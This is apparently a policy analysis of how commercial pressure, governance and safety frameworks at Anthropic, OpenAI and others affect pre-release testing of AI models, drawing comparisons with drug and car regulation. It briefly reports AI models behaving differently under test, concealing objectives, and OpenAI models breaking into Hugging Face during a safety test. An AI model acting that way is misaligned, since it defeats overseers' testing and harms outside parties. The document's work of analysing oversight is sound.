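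Critics say the system keeps good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that requiring companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe deterred innovation. Patients who suffer while a useful drug is in trials are harder to identify than patients injured by a bad one, so a regulator can expect more blame for approving a drug too early than too late.

Regulators can also face pressure for speed. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008) reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 under a system of target dates. It summarises a study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, published that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs given more time and scrutiny.

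FDA staff disputed the study's data. The deadline may also not explain its results, because reviewers might finish easy cases early and take until the deadline on doubtful ones. If so, the most doubtful drugs should have gone past the deadline, yet drugs that received more time did better. Hurried reviews are therefore a plausible explanation, though reviewers may also have used the extra time to settle their doubts about particular drugs. Outside testers of AI models face similar deadlines without the FDA's power to refuse approval.

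Required testing can also help companies sell their products. The US has traditionally demanded more clinical evidence for new medical devices than Europe, so many devices reached European patients first. Grennan and Town (2020) used coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, to study whether such testing is worth the delay. According to Galasso and Luo, they showed that strict requirements were important in persuading people to use stents, because testing eased doubts about quality. A company that counts only the sales it loses during testing will therefore overestimate the cost of delay. A company will find it harder to gain this benefit by testing voluntarily, because buyers may not believe a test that the seller designed and graded.

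### Carmakers certify themselves

Carmakers in the United States declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before they go on sale. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, collects complaints, investigates possible defects and can order a recall. This system delays new models little, but it depends on how actively the regulator enforces the standards. According to Bromiley and Marcus, carmakers at one point in the late 1970s recalled more cars than they produced, while critics in the early 1980s accused NHTSA of failing to enforce the law.

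European countries use type approval instead. A national authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, after an authorised technical service has tested examples or witnessed the maker's own tests. The authority also checks that later cars match the approved type, and the maker must apply again if it changes the design significantly. Carmakers can choose which country's authority to use, and they pay for the tests, so testers have some reason to be lenient.

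Companies can also cheat a fixed official test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Both European and American authorities had approved these cars. The US, like Europe, requires approval before sale for emissions, though not for crash safety. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model behaves differently under test, with the added difficulty that it may do so without anyone having intended it.

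Self-certification is easier to defend for crash safety than it would be for drugs. Engineers can crash a car into a barrier and immediately measure the force on a dummy's chest, and another laboratory can soon repeat the test. A test this quick cannot reveal a new drug's long-term side effects. AI models are closer to drugs in this respect, because developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its design and have to discover it through testing.

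### What carries over to AI

Car recalls are slow and incomplete. Bromiley and Marcus note that over 30% of drivers who receive a notice never bring the car in. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, or change it for every user, within hours. This greatly reduces the harm from flaws that someone notices quickly, and is a good reason not to require years of trials to find them.

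But it also removes most of the cost that might have made Ford more careful. The developer doesn't have to pay for parts or mechanics, and if Davidson and Worrell's finding applies to software, investors will barely react to a repair. The company's own losses then come mainly from lawsuits and reputational damage, both of which depend on people finding out what went wrong.

Harm is often harder to trace to an AI model than to a car. A crash leaves a wreck and a police report, but a person who received slightly worse medical advice may never learn that a model was at fault. If small harms are spread across millions of users, few of them will have a claim worth taking to court. A public database of reported harms, like the one the FDA keeps for most medical devices, could increase what a developer loses when its model causes harm, without any change to liability law. It would work better if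 companies had to report within a fixed time. Otherwise, the first company to admit a new kind of failure might suffer most, as the first carmaker in a cluster of recalls does.

Even a slow car recall eventually repairs most of the vehicles, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall the copies. This makes the case for required testing before release much stronger for models with published weights than for models that stay on the developer's servers.

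Drug-style approval would be hard to copy, however. Cancer researchers can count the patients who survived or whose tumours shrank, but there is no agreed measure of this kind for AI models. A good score on a set of dangerous questions may not predict what happens when criminals use the model. Models also change so quickly that a two-year trial would outlast several generations, and its results would apply to a product nobody used any more. Type approval handles changes better, because only important ones require a new application, but a regulator would still have to decide how much retraining makes a new model.

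AI developers can copy the staged order of drug trials more easily than their length. A drug is tested on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and each stage depends on the results of the last. Gradual releases of AI models follow a similar order, but the developer usually decides for itself whether to continue, whereas the FDA can halt a drug trial.

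## Ownership, financing terms and control at AI companies

The people who can halt an AI model's launch are mostly the developer's own executives and directors, so it matters who appoints them and who funds the company. Much of this information became public in 2026, when Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange and current and former directors testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of it describes the powers people hold, and there is much less evidence that anyone has used them to speed up or delay a model.

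### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned listing, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
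| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

Public shareholders will have no real say over who sits on Anthropic's board. The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders' majority normally decides the remaining seats (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

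Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the vote follows the split among Class A shareholders. The founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, as implied by the share counts in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They have pledged to give away 80% of that stake, but will keep their majority of the votes until the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. This protects them from shareholders who want either a faster launch or more testing.

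The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026, its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

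Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Anthropic's trust can block important decisions. According to Popular AI, however, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so their influence over any one launch is indirect. A trustee who thought a model needed another month of tests would have to persuade or replace the directors, and a launch decision may take only days.

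The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post, lists the directors as of 7 October. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the founders, held two of the seven seats, and an investors' representative held another. The trust had the right to fill the other four, but one had been empty since May. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, normally breaks ties, so a launch supported by the Amodeis and the investors' representative could have gone ahead even if all three directors chosen by the trust had opposed it.

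### How the trust can be overruled

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers described the trust's original design. The trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. A funding round could therefore strengthen the trust, which is unusual because investors normally gain influence by putting in more money.

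A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority, so the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned whether the trust had any real power.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see this override as a strength. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reports Fried's argument that trustees who know investors can remove them will push the company in the direction the trustees favor, but only to a limited extent. If Fried is right, the trust might get a model an extra month of testing but probably not an extra year.

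By October 2026, it was less clear who could overrule Anthropic's trust. That month, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders do so without the trust's consent, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus later that month. After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

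That would make staff opinion important. Employees often hold much of their wealth in their company's shares, which gives them a reason to resist a costly delay. But many people join Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, so the staff vote on such a delay would be hard to predict.

### What Anthropic owes and what unlocks its money

A company with little cash and large bills has a strong reason to hurry. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of computing commitments. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so at that rate it would need about 13 years of revenue to cover them. Other counts are lower. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future leases in the original filing, and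 *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) counts $671.5 billion of signed contracts.

Anthropic owes some of this money even if it doesn't need the computers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic will pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, but only as they deliver the capacity. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end any of these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

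Such contracts can raise the cost of delay. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and use $60 million of computing power. A week's delay would cost Anthropic $40 million if it paid only for the computing power it used, but $100 million if it had to pay for that power anyway and had no other use for it. In the simple testing-time model, with the other starting numbers unchanged, this difference shortens the best testing time from 5.1 weeks to 3.2. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a developer can usually use spare computers to train other models or serve existing customers.

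Anthropic does not look short of cash either. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, so it could easily survive a few weeks' delay. The commitments matter more over several years. They require Anthropic to keep making models that customers will pay for, which makes falling behind its rivals far more dangerous than postponing one launch.

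The contracts published with Anthropic's prospectus also contain conditions on funding. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding has milestones based on computing capacity, and its stake can't exceed 12%. Anthropic blacked out both the revenue targets and the capacity milestones.

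Google's condition resembles the milestone payments that can shorten testing in the simple model. It would give Anthropic a reason to launch early if the company were just short of a target as the date approached, but not if it was going to reach the target anyway. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later. The company may therefore already have passed some of the targets, but outsiders can't tell while they are secret.

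Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. Anthropic therefore needs less cash now but must pay more later. If the full $42 billion were outstanding, a year's interest would add about $3.9 billion to the debt.

None of these terms concerns safety tests or launch dates, and some of the suppliers' interests conflict. Google gains as an owner and supplier when a new Claude model attracts customers, but its own Gemini models may lose those customers.

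### What Anthropic told its investors about safety

A prospectus has to warn investors about what could reduce the value of their shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of the company's warnings that are relevant to safety testing. Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of the company's safety research, and a badly behaved model could undermine that work. The entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

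Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that a dispute over limits on the US government's use of its models could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. The company had refused to agree that the government could use the models for any lawful purpose, a term that could have allowed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models. The refusal suggests that Anthropic's leaders will accept a commercial loss on a matter of principle. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because restricting how customers use a model doesn't let a rival launch first, as delaying a release for testing could.

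Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. The company also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. The founders' votes protect it from impatient public shareholders but not from the pressure to keep up with competitors.

### OpenAI and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take outside investment but remained under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. With a cap that high, investors have almost as much reason to want an early launch as they would with no cap, at least until the company becomes extremely valuable.

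OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, and it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. According to Gioino, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The staff could overturn a legally valid decision because much of OpenAI's value lay in its employees, who were free to leave, and a partner with money and computers was willing to hire them. The staff also had money at stake. According to press reports at the time, they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

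Accounts differ on whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. Gioino says the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns. The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and former directors testified in 2026 that he had misled them. WilmerHale, a law firm hired to review the events, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

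The episode is therefore better evidence of who can remove a chief executive than of who can delay a model's release. A board that had only asked for three more weeks of testing would probably not have faced a mass resignation.

### OpenAI's restructuring

The capped-profit structure became an obstacle to raising money. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank disclosed that it could reduce a planned $40 billion investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. SoftBank's condition shows that an investor was willing to make funding depend on how OpenAI was governed, though the deadline applied to a legal change and not to a product.

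OpenAI's restructuring removed the profit cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of computing power from Microsoft, according to AIStockWire. OpenAI's signed computing contracts total $730.4 billion, and most have no published terms on how OpenAI could cancel them.

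The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied before OpenAI's restructuring could go ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, lists 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

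In the simple testing-time model, directors who followed this rule strictly would ignore the revenue lost through delay, count the harm to outsiders, and test for much longer. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that a delay would harm that mission by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Directors could then still treat delay as a reason to shorten testing. OpenAI also has not published what it counts as a safety and security decision.

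### Two requests for delay

A committee of the Foundation's board oversees these decisions. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel that can halt the release of an unsafe model. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, the committee's requests for more information before its final review also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

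Kolter's testimony is unusually good evidence because he was under oath and had direct knowledge, but it is one person's account of a committee he leads. The public doesn't know when or why the committee made its two requests for more time, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra time led to deeper testing.

Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee is strong enough for its job. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public evidence that the Foundation had staff to help with oversight. When asked in court whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

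The two boards also overlapped almost completely, with Kolter the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have a second such director by late October 2026 but had not named one when the report appeared. Two directors who joined in July sat on both boards, and each ran a company that was a significant customer of OpenAI.

A director who sits on both boards may have to approve a business plan on one and then judge a delay to that plan on the other. This overlap does not prove that directors put the company's revenue first. The Foundation also has its own financial interest, since its stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $200 billion and pays for its charitable work.

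The break-in at Hugging Face raised a further doubt about the committee's oversight. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a safety test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about earlier failures of this kind. The committee can't act on failures it hasn't heard about, and its power to halt a release would not have prevented an attack by models that OpenAI had not yet released.

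Fried, by contrast, worries that the Foundation's directors face too few limits of their own. No group of investors can remove them, whereas investors could once remove Anthropic's trustees. If this makes it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a listing.

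### AI developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which funds it from the profits of its other businesses, so it doesn't have to raise money from investors who could set launch milestones. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each, so other shareholders can't vote to force a faster launch. But Alphabet also puts its models into search, phones and office software. If a rival's model threatened those products, a delay could cost Alphabet more than it would cost a company that sells only AI.

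xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX, so its launch decisions depend heavily on his own risk appetite. Someone who wanted a pause would have to convince only one person, but so would someone who wanted to skip a test. xAI was once a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024, which shows how little the label binds a company whose owner no longer wants it.

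Neither developer has a publicly known equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation, and outsiders have no sworn testimony or published agreement from which to judge who could stop a release. This doesn't mean that the two developers test less.

### Formal rights against dependence on money and staff

Few of the powers on record have a known effect on a release.

| Holder | What the holder may do | Public evidence of use |
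|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | Two formal requests for delay, according to Kolter |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Two new directors in July 2026; no known removal |
| Anthropic's trust | Elect and remove most directors | It has filled seats; no known effect on a launch |
| Anthropic's founders | Cast 50.1% of general votes | None before the listing, when they receive the share |
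| Google | Tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue | Unknown |
| SoftBank | Invest less if OpenAI did not restructure in 2025 | OpenAI met the deadline |

This record can be read as evidence that special governance structures protect testing. Kolter's committee asked for delays and got them without opposition, and Anthropic's public shareholders will not be able to vote out directors who want to delay a release.

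The other reading is that any formal right will fail if it conflicts with a company's need for money and staff. Fried and Reiter support this with the case of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted in 2023, since Altman stayed and many people who cared about safety left.

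Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors, and nobody has seriously tested the arrangement at the third, Anthropic. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and the two failures involved far more drastic decisions than a request for more testing. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened the jobs and wealth of almost everyone at OpenAI, while postponing a model for a few weeks does very little harm to any employee or investor.

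Formal rights may therefore be enough to secure short delays but fail when a very valuable model needs a year-long one. The two delays at OpenAI are consistent with this, but management may have agreed to them because it already wanted more time. A long delay that the committee demanded and management opposed would be a better test, but nobody has publicly described one.

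## Company safety policies and the releases of rivals

Kolter's committee asked for its two delays in private, so outsiders can learn little from them about how much risk OpenAI accepts in general. They can learn more from developers' written safety rules, known as frontier safety policies, some of which set out what a company may do if a rival is less careful.

### From a threshold to a decision

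OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

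A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI tests models before release to see whether they may have reached that threshold. If a model has, the company must protect it from theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before launch. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

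The effect of these policies depends on the people who apply them. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can reject the advice of their Safety Advisory Group. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of which actions the framework demands, allows or discourages.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when a major part of their case is that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. This requirement gives the trust a more direct say than it has over ordinary business, but it applies to the risk reports Anthropic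 publishes every three to six months, not to each launch.

Written rules about how often to test can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

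### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

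Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

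In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the danger is low, but passing them doesn't show that the danger is high either. Laboratory trials might settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the protections that the old policy implied for future models may be impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

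Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a franker account in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the old requirements by then would have meant pausing development or coming close to a pause, potentially for years. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

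This is rare evidence from inside a company of how commercial stakes affect the reading of safety tests, and it complicates the case for strict promises. The more a bad result would hurt the company, the more tempting it is to read an unclear result as a good one. Removing the penalty should make honest reporting easier, but also removes a reason to fix the problem quickly. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

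### What remains of the promise

Version 3.0 still contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
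| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay in the table applies if a close rival has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. One careless competitor cancels the second commitment, even if every other competitor is careful. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

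Anthropic has since narrowed the gap slightly. In the 8 July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with published safety goals, and it grades itself on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, about three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. This fits Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards a target they can reach, although a company that sets its own targets can also choose easy ones.

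### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

The other replacement for the promise is the risk report, in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already testing the process.

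Reviewers see a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company openly. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, so they should have less reason than most outside testers to please Anthropic. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review, and the trust must approve the reviewers.

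But the policy gives outside reviewers no power to stop a release. They comment on a report the company's executives have already approved. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its models are capable enough to require a review. It should be less tempted to say they aren't than it was under the old policy, because a review costs the company far less than a pause.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

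OpenAI added its provision on rivals in its update of 15 April 2025. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

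Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. Criminals would probably use the rival's model. OpenAI could then lower its own figure to 90% and argue, perhaps correctly, that the overall danger had hardly changed. A third developer could make the same argument the next month. The conditions keep each company's safeguards stronger than the weakest developer's, but they allow every company to move closer to that level.

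The provision concerns safeguards and does not allow OpenAI to skip tests. According to Fortune, however, the same update changed tests of whether OpenAI's models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy from required to voluntary.

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

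Meta's policy can have a similar effect. As quoted by METR, it sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta counts rivals' models among the alternatives, each dangerous model a rival releases makes Meta's own less unique, and so less likely to cross the threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline.

xAI relies more on numerical scores, which do not change when a rival launches something. But its policy only lists thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". As of December 2025, METR counted xAI among the nine developers with conditions for halting a release, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development.

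### OpenAI's two rulebooks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy the laws of California and the European Union. The older *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

| | *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
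| Most dangerous abilities | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them on tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Careless rivals | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | No provision |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version and says it casts doubt on every commitment that appears only in the older one. OpenAI answers that the two apply together, and that its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires.

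The criticism is fair about the newer document's duties but not about its scope. The document covers much smaller disasters and adds risks such as the manipulation of public opinion, although OpenAI expects to deal with manipulation mostly by monitoring models after release rather than testing them beforehand. It also makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless. But if a company can be fined for breaking only one of its two documents, it has an obvious reason to put its more demanding promises in the one that carries no fine.

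The older document is also out of date. OpenAI said it would review it at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found it unchanged after 17 months. The document still didn't specify any safeguards for Critical models when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the company's High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of launching it without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's *Preparedness Framework* required, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work on its own initiative.

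OpenAI replied that it had to apply these safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

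The dispute comes from the layout of a table. One column describes the dangers of a High model, and OpenAI says there that long-range autonomy would make a model's hacking skills more dangerous. The next column lists the required safeguards, including protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company, with no condition about autonomy. Under long-range autonomy, a second table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" if a model is High in any category. This could apply to every High model, or only to those that also turn out to be autonomous.

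Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The first table supports him, because the list of safeguards contains no exception. The second table makes OpenAI's reading possible, though strained. The critics have a stronger case when they ask why the company explained its meaning only when it released the model.

They also doubt the finding about autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on substitutes, and the Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In its newer framework, OpenAI describes treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy in February, the safeguards would probably have been required even on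 its own reading.

GPT-5.3-Codex was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the interpretation that let it launch, though it may have held that interpretation sincerely. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

### Whether competition lowered the standards

The companies' own statements are the best evidence that competition affected their safety policies. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise begins with other developers, and OpenAI's provision applies only when a rival has been careless. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that promises by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog post also notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made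 the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round 12 days before the withdrawal.

Those dates are weak evidence about investors, as the blogger accepts. Anthropic's value was rising so fast that almost any change of policy would have followed a large funding round, and Karnofsky had been pushing for this change for about a year. He says his main aim was to correct design flaws. He adds that the promise was never as firm as it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers made no similar commitments.

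Competition therefore clearly affected what the companies were willing to promise, but its effect on their testing is much less certain. Anthropic gave up its promise before keeping it required a long pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused.

### Whether one company's restraint protects anyone

Anthropic bases its argument for conditional promises on the assumption that restraint by one developer achieves little if the others carry on. How true this is depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so careful developers offer little protection once a careless one has caught up. Until then, they offer considerable protection and give the public some months to prepare.

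Other harms come from one particular model. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, better precautions at OpenAI alone would have prevented the attack, regardless of how well other companies had secured their models. Even in Gan's model of a shared catastrophe, restraint by one of three developers produced about a quarter of the benefit of a rule binding all three.

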